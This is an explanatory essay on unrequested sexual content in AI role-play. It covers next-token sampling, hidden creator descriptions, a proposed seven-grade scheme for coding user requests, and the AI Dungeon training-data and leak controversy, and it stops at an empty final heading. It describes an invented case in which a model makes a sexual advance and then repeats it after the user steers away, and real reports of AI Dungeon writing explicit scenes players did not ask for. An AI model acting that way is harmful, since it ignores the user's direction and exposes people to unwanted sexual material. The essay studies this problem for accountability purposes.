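# Unrequested sexual content in AI role-play: telling the user's instructions from the model's own tendencies, and deciding who is responsible

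## How a model continues a role-play, and what is in dispute when it turns sexual

In AI role-play, a person and a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take turns adding to a story. Usually the person plays one character and the model writes the words and actions of another. Some people use a general-purpose chatbot, while others use specialised products where they pick a ready-made character to talk to.

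Some role-plays are sexual because the user wants them to be. In others, the model introduces the sexual content and the user complains that nobody asked for it. An unrequested sexual turn is a model reply that introduces sexual content the user neither asked for nor clearly invited. People who argue about such a turn tend to attribute it either to the model's own tendencies or to the user leading the model there. Choosing between these explanations takes some knowledge of how a model produces a reply, because several parties write the text that the reply continues.

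The user writes the setup, meaning everything they contribute to start and steer the story: the premise, genre, characters, any limits, and each later turn. A creator, often a stranger to the user, may have written the character. The platform is the company that offers the product, and the developer is the company that trained the underlying model. One company can be both.

### The mapmakers

In a role-play, two rival mapmakers, both adults, share a sea voyage. The user plays one of them and has asked for an adventure. The model plays the other, whom a creator has described as "charming and devoted" in text the user cannot fully see. The story opens with a greeting at turn 1 and moves on to storms, bad charts and professional jealousy. At turn 12 the user writes that one mapmaker takes the other's hand on a pitching deck and thanks her warmly. At turn 13 the model writes a sexual advance.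 The user steers the story back to the voyage in two short messages (turns 14 and 15). At turn 16 the model repeats the advance.

The case is invented and deliberately ambiguous. The user wrote something warm, the visible text contained nothing sexual before turn 13, and the creator's two adjectives could be read as inviting sexual content or not.

### How the model produces a reply

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, boil the work of a language model down to one question: given a sequence of tokens, which token is likely to come next? A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Formally, the model is a conditional probability distribution,

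P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ),

where w₁ … wₙ is all the text so far (the context) and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. The software draws one token at random, roughly in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and computes a fresh distribution. It repeats this until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step.

So an early draw that looks harmless can change the odds of everything after it. Suppose the reply at turn 13 could begin with the mapmaker laughing and pointing at the compass, or with her keeping hold of the hand. Neither opening is sexual, but the model continues from whichever one was drawn, and a sexual turn may be more likely after the second.

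A transcript also records only one of the many ways the role-play could have continued. It looks the same whether the model had a 2 percent or a 60 percent chance of writing the advance. One transcript therefore doesn't show how often the model would write the advance, and an investigator can estimate that only by generating many fresh replies from the same point.

### Who wrote the text before turn 13

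The context holds a good deal more than the conversation on the user's screen. In a typical role-play product it has these layers:

| Layer | Who writes it | In the mapmakers case |
|---|---|---|
| Platform instructions | The platform | Hidden rules on style and permitted content |
| Character description | The creator | "Charming and devoted", and whatever else the creator put there |
| Greeting | The creator, in the character's voice | Turn 1 |
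| Stored memory | Software, from the user's earlier chats | Nothing on a first voyage; otherwise notes on past stories |
| User turns | The user | The request for an adventure, the hand on the deck, the steering away |
| Earlier replies | The model | Turns 3 to 11 and, by turn 16, the advance itself |

Some of these layers last longer than others. According to *Character Design*, a documentation page for the role-play program SillyTavern, the program sends the character's name, description, personality summary and scenario to the model with every request. It sends the greeting once, at the start, and keeps sample dialogue only until the chat history fills the available space. The model therefore still receives the word "devoted" at turn 16, as it did at turn 3.

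The user's opening request has no such protection. Every model can process only a limited amount of context, and in a long chat the oldest turns usually drop out. In SillyTavern's example, a model has a limit of 2,048 tokens and the character definition takes up 1,000, which leaves room for about three exchanges. With a limit that small, the request for an adventure would be gone before turn 13, while the creator's adjectives would remain. Current models have far higher limits, which sixteen turns would rarely exceed, but a role-play that runs for weeks still can.

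Users often can't tell that any of this is happening. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the definitions allow for several layers that a user may never learn of. OpenAI can add "system" messages. A business that builds a product on the model can add "developer" messages, which is a different use of the word: this "developer" is a customer of the company that trains the model. Such a customer may even insert "assistant" messages that the model never generated. In ChatGPT, the software trims conversations that grow too long, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a revision of the document in August 2026.)

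The same document ranks the layers by authority. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank the user's, and the model's own earlier messages have no authority at all. Those earlier messages still affect the next reply, because the ranking only covers which instructions the model ought to follow, while the probabilities depend on all the text in the context, including text that isn't an instruction. The greeting and the advance at turn 13 therefore both influence the next reply, though neither has any authority as an instruction.

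### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the context and on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network. The developer sets the weights in stages before anyone uses the model.

In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting network to an author, giving the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. Continuing the story plausibly requires some representation of what each of them believes and wants. A network that can do this for David and Linda can do it for rival mapmakers, and it can draw on the novels, screenplays and web forums it was trained on.

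Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of texts, typically sample conversations in which the assistant behaves as the developer would like. In preference training, people or another model judge whole replies, and an algorithm makes replies like the favoured ones more probable and the others less probable. Developers call these later stages post-training.

Training is finished before the greeting appears on the screen. The user's words change the context but not the model's weights. Training gives the model a prior, which is a tendency to produce a kind of content before the user's words have any effect. A model with a strong prior towards romance may turn a scene romantic with very little prompting.

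### The model as a player of roles

Shanahan and colleagues proposed role-play as a way to talk about these systems without treating them as people. A hidden prompt briefly describes a character. The most plausible continuation of the dialogue is what such a character would say, so the output reads like a performance of the part. But the description is short, and the conversation adds to it and sometimes overwrites it, so a user can, "deliberately or unwittingly", coax the system into a part that its designers never intended.

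They then qualify their metaphor. An actor studies a character in advance, while a language model commits to no single character and is closer to an improviser. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and has it reveal the answer. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because those answers had narrowed a range of possible objects without settling on one.

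The mapmaker works in the same way. At turn 3, it was still undecided whether she was devoted to her craft, to her rival as a friend, or to her rival romantically. The creator's description and the early turns fit all three versions of her. The clasped hand at turn 12 also fits all three, though perhaps not equally well. Turn 13 established which version she was, and every later reply has that version in its context.

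Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, which have only been through pretraining, and thought it unclear how well the metaphor applies after post-training. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, argue that it still largely applies, because post-training refines one particular character, the helpful Assistant, which the model continues to simulate. They say they are unsure how complete this account is. The role-play account is therefore a good working description of a commercial role-play product, though some doubt remains.

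Marks and colleagues consider it reasonable to speak of the beliefs and goals of a character in a story that a model generates, but fraught to speak that way of the model itself. On this account, the mapmaker's desire for her rival doesn't imply that the network wants anything, so "the model wanted it" is a poor first description.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that characters in these conversations may plausibly have real beliefs and desires. They reason that attributing such states to a character is the most efficient way to predict what it will do next, and that on one theory of mind this is enough for the character to have them. They don't try to show that the theory is true. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom they are answering, holds that the lasting companion is an illusion in the user's mind,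 since different machines in different cities may process successive steps of one conversation. This disagreement has little bearing on the complaint about turn 13. Keeling and Street place the character in the exchange between user and model and reject the idea that the model behind it has a mind of its own, so even if the mapmaker's desire were real, it would be hers and not the model's.

The claim that "the model wanted it" is worth keeping only as a description of the model's prior. If the weights make sexual advances likely across many innocent setups, that tendency is a property of the model, and the developer can measure and change it.

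"The user made it" fails for a different reason. The user wrote only one or two of the six layers and could not read some of the others. Turn 12 may well have made an advance more likely, but people often make things more likely without asking for them. Keeling and Street describe two friends playing the tabletop role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*. Each keeps a running model of both characters and has some licence to surprise the other within limits they both understand. When one oversteps, the other can drop out of character and talk about the rules. That licence matters because an improvising partner who never added anything would be useless. A user who starts a role-play has agreed to some surprises, and the dispute is over whether the advance was one of them.

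### Three questions that disputes run together

A complaint about turn 13 usually combines three questions: what caused the turn, whether the user asked for it, and who is responsible for it.

Saying that the clasped hand caused the advance means that the advance would have been less likely if the user had written something else, such as a handshake or an order to reef the sails. Several causes can also combine. The hand may have mattered only because the description said "devoted", and both may have mattered only because of how the developer trained the model.

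Whether the user asked for sexual content depends on what their words meant in the story. A request can be implicit. In OpenAI's document, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate counts as lifting the default against swearing, even though the user never mentions swearing. Deciding whether a warm thank-you on a ship's deck lifts a comparable default requires interpreting the scene. Measuring probabilities can't settle the question, because a phrase could triple the chance of a sexual reply without being a request for one.

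Responsibility for an unrequested sexual turn depends on control, knowledge and role as well as on cause. Suppose re-running the role-play with altered wording showed that most of the effect came from one word the creator wrote, "devoted". The creator may have meant loyalty and had no way to test the word. The platform could have tested it, and could also have made the model follow the user's change of subject. The platform could then be more responsible than the creator, even though the creator's word was the main cause.

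Whether the user's message triggered a sexual reply, whether the user requested it, and whether the model has a general sexual bias are separate questions, and treating them as one produces bad arguments. A platform may show that the user's message triggered the reply and wrongly conclude that the user requested it. A user who shows that they requested nothing may wrongly conclude that the model must have a general sexual bias.

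### Present from the start, or developed along the way

Possible causes include a prior, which is present from the model's first reply, and drift, which is an unrequested change in the model's behaviour over the course of a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracks a related shift away from the default Assistant character in some kinds of conversation. Priors and drift need different fixes, but it is often impossible to tell which is present from a transcript alone.

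A model's first sexual advance can easily come as late as turn 13 even if the chance of one has been the same in every reply, though to the user it will feel like a change. Take a made-up figure and suppose that each reply in this kind of story has a 5 percent chance of containing an advance. The creator wrote the greeting, so turn 13 is the model's sixth reply. The chance that the first five replies contain no advance is about 77 percent (0.95 to the fifth power). Over thirty replies, the chance of at least one advance is about 79 percent.

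Drift would mean that the chance of sexual content had itself risen, say from 1 percent at turn 3 to 20 percent at turn 13, because of text that the user had not meant as encouragement. A simpler possibility is that the chance stayed low until turn 12 and then jumped at the clasped hand. The hand would then be a cue, meaning a passage that prompted the sexual content.

The repeated advance at turn 16 is strong evidence that the model failed to follow the user's lead, since it came after two messages pointing away from sex. It is much weaker evidence that the model has a prior toward sexual content, though a user would naturally take it as confirmation of one. By then the advance at turn 13 was part of the context, and models have a strong tendency to continue in the vein of the preceding text, so the repeat may owe more to turn 13 than to anything in the model's training.

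## Reading the transcript for what the user asked for, implied and refused

The advance at turn 13 followed a clasped hand, and the one at turn 16 followed two messages about the voyage. To decide whether the user asked for either, a reader has to grade what the user wrote in a way that a second reader could repeat. Social scientists do this by coding, which means defining categories in advance, with rules and examples, and assigning each passage to one. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) coded the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They began with 53 categories and cut them to 28, each of which applies either to the user's messages or to the chatbot's. Every category came with examples that fit and examples that didn't, with reasons for each.

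Reviewers of a disputed sexual turn likewise need to separate what each speaker wrote. The seven grades below are a working proposal and have not been validated.

### Who wrote each passage

The coder starts with everything the model received, including text the user can't see, and records who wrote each passage. On Character.AI, a platform where people create chatbots for one another, a creator can add up to 32,000 characters of instructions and keep them private. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text reaches the model. They made 40 copies of one chatbot, stated its age in one of four fields, and asked each copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer, so a coder who reads only the greeting can miss instructions that the model received.

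Even text under the user's name needs checking. Character.AI displays AI-generated "chat starters", so the user may have clicked on an opening message rather than written it. Many programs also let users discard a reply and generate another. The final transcript doesn't show whether the user chose a sexual reply over chaste ones or gave up after discarding other sexual ones, so the coder should ask for the discarded replies too.

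The coder should grade only the user's passages, reading them in light of what the user could see. A hidden instruction may have caused the advance, but it can't change what the user meant by taking someone's hand. The coder should grade turn 12 before reading turn 13, because a clasped hand looks more suggestive to someone who knows what came next. Mixing in transcripts that never turned sexual helps keep coders from guessing what follows.

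### Seven grades

The grades run from asking for sexual content to refusing it. The coder grades genre once, because it is part of the setup, and grades the rest turn by turn. Silence and redirection are responses to a sexual turn, but a user can also refuse in advance by setting a limit in the opening request.

| Grade | What the user does | For this grade | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | Asks for sexual content outright | The literal meaning is sexual | The user later withdrew the request, or asked for something narrower |
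| Clear invitation | Leaves the next move to the model, in a scene that makes little sense unless that move is sexual | The scene has no other purpose | The plot explains the scene just as well, or the user invited only a kiss |
| Genre that makes sex likely | Starts a kind of story that usually contains sex | The user chose an erotic premise or tag | The creator chose it, or the genre often stops at courtship |
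| Ambiguous cue | Writes warmth, touch or a compliment | A romantic reading is possible but not needed | The user had ruled out romance, or has added so many cues that they amount to an invitation |
| Silence | Neither joins in nor moves away | The message leaves the scene where it was | The user adds to the sexual thread, or changes the scene |
| Redirection | Moves the story elsewhere | A new place or task follows straight after the advance | The user postpones the sexual thread but keeps it open |
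| Refusal | Says no, as author or as character | The user steps outside the story to say it | Only the character refuses, in a romance that the user planned to begin with rejection |

Philosophers of language distinguish requests from invitations. A request asks the hearer to do something the speaker wants. *Dangerous Liaisons* (Bianchi, 2022) reviews accounts in which an invitation opens a possibility and signals a hope, but leaves the other party free to decline. A user who tells the model to write the mapmakers' night together has made a request, whereas writing that one mapmaker kisses the other and leads her to her cabin is probably an invitation.

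### What turn 12 implies

The dispute is over what the clasped hand implies, since it is not a request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher H. P. Grice's theory as influential in explaining such cases. Grice used the term "conversational implicature" for what a speaker conveys without literally saying it. He assumed that people in a conversation cooperate by being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as they need to be. When someone's words seem to fall short of this, the hearer looks for a further meaning that would meet these standards. If a sailor answers the question "Can you read a chart?" with "I can read a compass", the hearer concludes that she can't read a chart.

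To apply the theory to turn 12, the coder asks whether the clasped hand needs a sexual meaning to be a sensible contribution to the story. It doesn't, because the deck is pitching, and thanking a rival after chapters of jealousy is a development in its own right.

A second test uses Grice's observation that a speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. Bottyan argues that cancellability is the only one of Grice's six features of implicature that works as a practical criterion. "She took her rival's hand and thanked her warmly, as one sailor thanks another" reads naturally, but "Write a sex scene, but I'm not asking for anything sexual" contradicts itself. The test therefore separates explicit requests from anything weaker, but it can't separate a clear invitation from an ambiguous cue, since a user could cancel either. To tell those two apart, the coder has to go back to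 whether the scene makes sense without sex.

By these tests, turn 12 is an ambiguous cue. The earlier turns contain only storms, charts and rivalry. If the user had written a compliment at turn 8 and a shared blanket at turn 10, there would be a stronger case for grading turn 12 higher, because several small cues can together amount to an invitation even if none does alone.

Coders can also read sexual suggestion into a transcript that doesn't contain it. Bianchi cites social psychology research that found men tend to read sexual intent into women's friendly body language, including casual touch. This tendency could affect how coders interpret a detail such as a clasped hand, so a panel of coders should include both men and women.

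### After the advance

Suppose at turn 14 the lookout shouts that there is land ahead, and at turn 15 the user's mapmaker unrolls a chart and asks where the reef lies. Both turns count as redirection, which falls between silence and refusal. They move the scene to another part of the ship and give the characters something else to do, but nobody has said no.

Defending turn 16 on the grounds that the user was only playing coy would need support from the user's own text, and there is none. Bianchi distinguishes four ways in which a real refusal can fail: the hearer doesn't recognise it as a refusal, thinks it insincere, thinks the speaker has no authority to refuse, or thinks it hides the speaker's true feelings. A coder can make versions of these mistakes by finding the messages too indirect to count, taking them for the delays common in romances, letting the creator's word "devoted" override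 the user, or deciding that the user's mapmaker secretly wanted the advance. The user's text doesn't support any of these readings either.

Turn 13 therefore remains open to some dispute and turn 16 to very little, even for someone who took the hand for an invitation.

### When character and author want different things

Real transcripts are often harder, because the user writes both as a person and as a character. Roda Martínez, in *Consent Using Analog Role-Playing in the Classroom*, uses Fine's 1983 distinction between three layers of role-play: the person, the player and the character. When a mapmaker character swears to drown her rival, that is no evidence that the player wants a murder. For the same reason, her flirting is weak evidence that the player wants sex. Bowman and Hugaas, in *Philosophies of Psychological Safety in Analog Role-playing Game Discourses*, point out that a character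 may have looser limits than the player. Their example is a player so immersed in playing an immortal, desensitised vampire that they stop checking their own limits.

A character may also refuse something the user wants. For instance, a user who has asked for a love story between sworn enemies may have her character reject the first kiss because that's how such stories go. The coder should therefore give most weight to notes the user writes outside the story, less to narration that sets the direction of a scene, and least to a character's dialogue. For example, a note in brackets asking to keep to the voyage outweighs anything the mapmaker says.

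Some users speak as themselves in role-play. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) has a codebook category for whether Character.AI users talk to a chatbot as themselves or through a persona. When someone speaks as themselves, "I don't want to" is the user's own refusal. Even a persona offers limited protection, because players often feel what their characters feel, which MediaCommons' *Safety Tools and Consent Mechanics* calls "bleed".

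### Romance without a request for sex

Tabletop role-players limit a story's content with "lines" and "veils", terms that Bowman and Hugaas trace to the game designer Ron Edwards. A line is content that the group agrees to leave out, while a veil is content that happens in the story but fades to black instead of being described. A user who asks for a romance has permitted courtship, but the request leaves open whether the characters have sex, how soon, and whether the text describes it.

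A user who picks a genre known for explicit scenes, or a character with an erotic tag, has reason to expect such a scene, and that is a fair reason to give the setup the third grade. But the choice isn't a request for sex at whatever moment the model produces it. Users seem to draw this distinction too. Among reviews of the companion app Replika, *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found complaints even from people who had chosen the romantic-partner setting. The question hardly arises in the mapmakers case, because the user asked for an adventure.

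### Playing on, and taking permission back

Carrying on for another twenty turns after an advance doesn't prove that the user liked it, though a platform may argue that it does. People keep playing for other reasons. Femia, in *Uninformed Consent in TTRPGs*, analysed 303 stories that players had posted on Reddit about bad game masters, the people who run tabletop games. In 24 of them, players worried that raising a problem would spoil the game. One wasn't enjoying it but kept quiet because nobody else had complained. The stories come largely from forums that invite complaints, so they show that this happens but not how often. Someone alone with a chatbot also has no fellow players to disappoint, though they may have weeks of story to lose.

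The content of the next messages is better evidence than their number. A user who develops the sexual thread has accepted it up to that point, while one who writes about the reef instead is trying to steer away from it. A reply of only "she says nothing" supports neither conclusion. Bianchi explains that lawyers and philosophers object to treating silence as consent in real encounters because people may freeze when confronted and because earlier intimacy doesn't establish agreement to what follows.

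Permission can also end. Bianchi quotes a Yale University policy under which consent to one act isn't consent to another, past consent doesn't carry forward, and either party can revoke it at any time. Bowman and Hugaas similarly note that a player may find halfway through a game that content they had accepted now feels too risky. For the coder, the user's latest statement on a subject therefore replaces earlier ones, and it still counts after it has dropped out of the model's context. A stored note about a love affair on last month's voyage doesn't give permission for one on this voyage.

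The comparison with real encounters is limited because nobody in a text role-play touches anyone and the user can close the window. Requiring a clear yes before every romantic turn would also suit some people badly. Bowman and Hugaas note that some players prefer others to act without checking with them first, even at a higher risk. The coder can apply the rules on silence and withdrawal without requiring a clear yes each time.

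### What creators set up on Character.AI, and what users complain about

A platform might argue that anyone who opens a chat on a character site expects romance. Kieserman and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on this. Between April and August 2025, they collected 5.76 million character descriptions by about 338,000 creators on Character.AI. They analysed 2,468 of them: the 1,468 most popular, by likes and by number of messages, and 1,000 English ones chosen at random. They also read 2,078 Reddit posts from seven forums.

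Sixty-three percent of the popular descriptions and 51 percent of the random ones set up an intimate relationship between the character and the user. Another 5 and 6 percent, respectively, were clearly non-intimate, and the rest were neither. So it would often be reasonable to expect romance, but the figures don't show that it would be reasonable to expect sex. The researchers counted anything from a marriage to a secret crush as intimate, and gave "charming" as an example of a trait suggesting that romance was likely. By that standard, the mapmaker, who is "charming and devoted", might well count as an intimate character. The description also records what the creator wanted, and a user may want something else, such as arguments with a charming rival.

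On Reddit, a small group of users complained about how readily characters turned to romance or sex. One wanted a character to fall in love slowly but got a marriage proposal after a single compliment. Others found the advances disturbing, particularly in family role-plays. One suspected that the training data contained fan fiction with doubtful consent. Far more users complained of too little sexual content after Character.AI tightened its filters, which sometimes cut off a reply midway. Some shared advice on getting around the filters. The researchers give no counts for this comparison.

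The users disagreed about who was to blame. Some blamed the platform. Others blamed creators, including one who attributed bad experiences to creators not knowing how to use the site. Some creators accepted the blame and withdrew their characters to rework them, while others added disclaimers to the greeting saying they didn't fully control what the character would say. Other users blamed the person chatting and asked what that person had done to make the character behave that way. Some also believed that characters learn from other people's chats, which would make strangers partly responsible. The posts contain no tests that could show who was right.

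The study's main limit is that Kieserman and colleagues read descriptions and posts, not users' conversations, so they can't say how often characters make unrequested advances or whether the people complaining had given a cue. Their closest evidence comes from their own test chats, in which one researcher asked a character its age and the dialogue soon took on intimate undertones. Other Reddit research has the same gap. *Technically Love* (2026) found complaints about both unsolicited advances and restrictions in another collection of posts. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that fewer than 8 percent of posts about relationships with chatbots centred on sexual role-play, but cautions that this measures what people choose to post about. Forum rules and embarrassment could both lower the figure.

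### How two careful coders can disagree

Two careful coders could grade turn 12 differently. One might see rivals whose hostility has finally eased, a familiar moment in romances, and grade it a clear invitation. The other might remember that the user asked for an adventure and grade it an ambiguous cue. They disagree about how much weight to give the conventions of fiction against the user's opening request, so the codebook needs a rule for this.

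The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the proportion expected if each had assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders label 100 sexual turns as invited or uninvited and agree on 80. One calls 42 invited and the other 38. Chance agreement is then 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.62, or about 0.52, and kappa is about 0.58.

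High raw agreement can be misleading when one label is rare. If the coders agree on 90 turns out of 100 but each labels only 7 as invited, chance agreement is about 0.87 and kappa is only 0.23. Weighted kappa is more suitable for a scale of seven ordered grades, because it treats a disagreement between neighbouring grades as less serious than one between request and refusal.

Kieserman and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.82 on the character descriptions, though they found it harder to agree on power imbalance than on unhealthy attachment, which often showed in single words such as "jealous". They didn't compute kappa for the Reddit posts because they wanted to capture the range of experiences rather than count them. Moore and colleagues studied real conversations, and their human coders reached 0.613 on a version of kappa for larger groups. Agreement between the humans and the language model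 that labelled the full set was 0.566. The model's input for each message included only the three messages before it, which for turn 13 of the mapmakers story would leave out the request for an adventure.

Moore and colleagues coded in three rounds and revised their definitions after examining where the human and machine labels differed. Coders can do the same with turn 12, but discussion won't always produce agreement, and coders who share a mistaken assumption will agree on the wrong label. If careful readers remain split between clear invitation and ambiguous cue, the lower grade is better because more of them would have recognized a clear invitation.

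## Checking whether the training data supplied the content

The clasped hand at turn 12 was at most an ambiguous cue, so the user's wishes don't explain the advance at turn 13, but the model's prior might. If so, the prior came from texts that somebody chose to train on, and finding those texts would shift the question of responsibility away from the user. The makers and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, argued publicly about this in 2021, after players recovered some of the training data.

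### How a prior forms

Nick Walton, who created AI Dungeon, told Harris (2020) in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2* that a model learning to predict the next word also learns to predict the next event. A model trained on enough love stories will therefore learn that two rivals who clasp hands on a pitching deck may soon kiss.

The prediction depends on which kind of story the text so far resembles. If there were only two kinds, the chance of an advance at turn 13 would be

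P(advance) = P(romance) × P(advance | romance) + P(adventure) × P(advance | adventure),

where every term also depends on the context. Suppose the first twelve turns give a 10 percent chance that the story is a romance and a 90 percent chance that it is an adventure. Suppose also that an advance comes next in 30 percent of such romances and 1 percent of such adventures. The total is about 4 percent. Now the developer fine-tunes the model on companion chats, most of them romantic, and the same twelve turns give a 50 percent chance of a romance. The total rises to about 16 percent, although the user hasn't changed a word. A network doesn't do this sum explicitly, and real stories mix genres, but training can shift the odds in this way.

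The sum also implies that an investigator learns more from how often stories with innocent openings turn sexual than from the number of sexual scenes in the data. A collection of stories that are plainly erotic from the first line might barely affect the mapmakers' story, which doesn't resemble them, while a few hundred adventures that turn sexual halfway through could affect it a good deal.

### Where to look

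The fine-tuning data is the easiest place to start, because it is small enough for people to read at least part of it. A keyword search for "naked" can return descriptions of flames, so someone has to read the matches in context. In preference data, the investigator also needs to record which of the two replies the graders preferred, because an unrequested advance in the rejected reply would have taught the model to avoid such advances.

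Pretraining data is far larger, and most companies keep it private. Where it is open, an investigator can search it with automated classifiers. Almost any collection of web text that large will contain sexual writing, so finding some means little unless the investigator measures how common it is and compares that rate with a baseline.

Another check is to run the versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning on the same innocent openings. If 1 percent of the earlier version's continuations contain a sexual advance and 6 percent of the later version's do, fine-tuning strengthened the tendency. If the rate is 6 percent for both, the tendency probably dates from pretraining. The comparison is a little rough because a model fresh from pretraining hasn't been trained to chat, so the investigator has to lay out the role-play as a script or a story, and that layout may itself suggest a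 genre.

Finally, an investigator can look for tracers, which are rare names that could only have come from a known text. Suppose the model calls the mapmakers' ship the *Ostrelline*, and the only known ship of that name is in an erotic web serial. The model almost certainly trained on the serial or on something that copied from it. This explains the name, but the advance could have come from many other love stories. The evidence that the advance came from the serial would be stronger if the model also reproduced the serial's plot.

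### AI Dungeon, 2019 to 2023

Walton built AI Dungeon on GPT-2, which OpenAI had pretrained on 40 gigabytes of web text. He fine-tuned the version he released in December 2019 on interactive stories scraped from ChooseYourStory.com, according to *2019*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games. The stories came to about 30 megabytes, less than 0.1% of the pretraining text.

The game had 100,000 players within a week. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some of them soon complained about sexual themes they hadn't asked for. In one example, players tried to travel by mounting a dragon, and the story continued with the sexual sense of "mounting". The player's word was a cue, but a model less likely to produce sexual text would have continued with the players riding the dragon. Walton acknowledged the problem within days, and his company,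 Latitude, later added an optional "safe mode" that filtered certain words.

In mid-2020, Latitude gave paying players access to GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, but the complaints continued. A reporter for Utah Business turned safe mode off for a first game and played a princess rescuing her kingdom, and the story became extremely graphic. Walton told the reporter that makers of a conventional game start with nothing and add each possibility, while makers of an AI game have to work out how to constrain one in which everything is already possible.

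The date of the first complaints helps identify the source. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* says that content problems began only with GPT-3, which would point to that model's pretraining. Wired's account is more convincing because it describes Walton responding to complaints in 2019. The problem therefore appeared under two different OpenAI models. The cause could be Latitude's fine-tuning stories, if Latitude used them for both models, but it could equally be the web text used to pretrain both.

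In April 2021, OpenAI told Latitude that some players were using the game to generate sexual content involving minors. Latitude introduced a filter for such content within weeks, but it worked badly and flagged a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. One player told Vice that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle (*Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*). Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, and the company banned players, some automatically.

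Players responded by investigating the training data. A pseudonymous author, Aurora, recovered the fine-tuning file in May 2021 and described it in *AuroraPurgatio*. Walton had deleted the file from the game's public code repository on 8 December 2019, but the repository kept old versions. The file held the text of 93 hand-picked stories. Aurora searched it for key terms and found sexual and violent material of kinds that Latitude was now filtering.

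Aurora then had to show that the file had shaped the models people were playing with in 2021. Walton had confirmed on Twitter that it was the training data for the 2019 model. For the later models, Aurora tested unusual character names from the stories, such as Doctor Kovas. Players already joked about how often these characters turned up in their games. When Aurora typed the names in, the game put the characters in the same situations as in the original stories. 50 Years of Text Games reports that writers at ChooseYourStory also noticed their characters' names appearing suspiciously often.

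This is good evidence that the models learned from those stories, but weaker evidence that they did so during fine-tuning, because the stories were on a public website and OpenAI might have collected them too. Typing the same names into GPT-3 without Latitude's fine-tuning would have tested this, but Aurora's method doesn't include that comparison. Fine-tuning is still the more likely explanation because the names came up so often in ordinary play.

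Aurora, who is openly hostile to Latitude, went further and called the fine-tuning the primary source of the content for which the company was punishing players. The audit doesn't establish that, because a keyword search shows only what a file contains, and a tracer shows only that a model learned from it. Neither method shows how often the game would have produced the same content without the fine-tuning.

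Latitude later gave its own account in *OpenAI and Filters*, an AI Dungeon help page with a 2023 copyright notice. The company says that community members found unsafe data in its fine-tuning set and that it should have screened the data better. It removed the unsafe text and trained a new model. It then discovered that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data, and the game continued to generate unsafe content.

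The retraining is the closest thing to an experiment in this case. If the 93 stories had been the only source, removing the offending passages should have stopped the problem, but it continued. Latitude gives no rates from before and after, so we can't tell how much the cleaning helped, if at all. The company also had a reason to attribute the problem to OpenAI, whose content policy it had just been struggling to meet.

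Latitude also admits that it banned some players for content they hadn't written. A commenter on Techdirt's article says this could happen when a player submitted the game's own text back to it to get the next passage, and the filter treated that text as the player's input. Nobody has verified the comment, but it fits how these products work, since they feed a model's earlier replies back to it as part of the context. A system that checks the context without recording who wrote each passage will sometimes attribute text to the wrong author.

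### What the 31 percent counted

A security researcher found a flaw that exposed private AI Dungeon stories, downloaded many of them, and reported that 31 percent of 188,000 adventures were sexually explicit. AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability* confirms that someone accessed its systems between 15 and 19 April 2021. The figure might suggest that players, rather than the model, introduced the sexual content, which would support the company against its players.

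The researcher's own report, *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), explains how the count worked. The download contained 343,000 adventures with 12 million actions, where an action is one contribution by the player or the game. The researcher discarded everything the game had written, the opening prompts, multiplayer games, copied adventures, and any adventures beyond a user's first five. That left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million actions typed by players. An adventure counted as explicit if any of those actions contained a word used only in a sexual context. By this rule, 59,100 adventures (31.4 percent) were explicit. With a looser list of words, the share was 46.3 percent.

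The average adventure in the sample had about 21 player actions, and a single word in one of them was enough to count the whole adventure as sexual. Vice nevertheless reported that roughly half of the game's content was porn.

These figures don't show whether the player or the game used sexual language first, because they leave out the game's text. An explicit word in a player's fifteenth action counts the same whether the player was starting a sexual scene, joining one the game had started, or telling a character to stop. If the game made an advance and the player responded by walking out of the tavern, the adventure doesn't count as explicit. The published data lists phrases and the number of adventures containing each, but not the order of events, and the researcher deleted the original stories to protect players' privacy.

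The count shows that many players willingly wrote sexual material, since it would be odd if players were only responding to the game in all 59,100 adventures, but it doesn't show how many. The Utah Business reporter claimed the opposite, that most of the pornographic content came from the AI rather than the players, and gave no count for that either. Someone with the full 12 million actions could have found the first sexual passage in each adventure and recorded whether the player or the AI wrote it.

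### When a model ignores most of what it read

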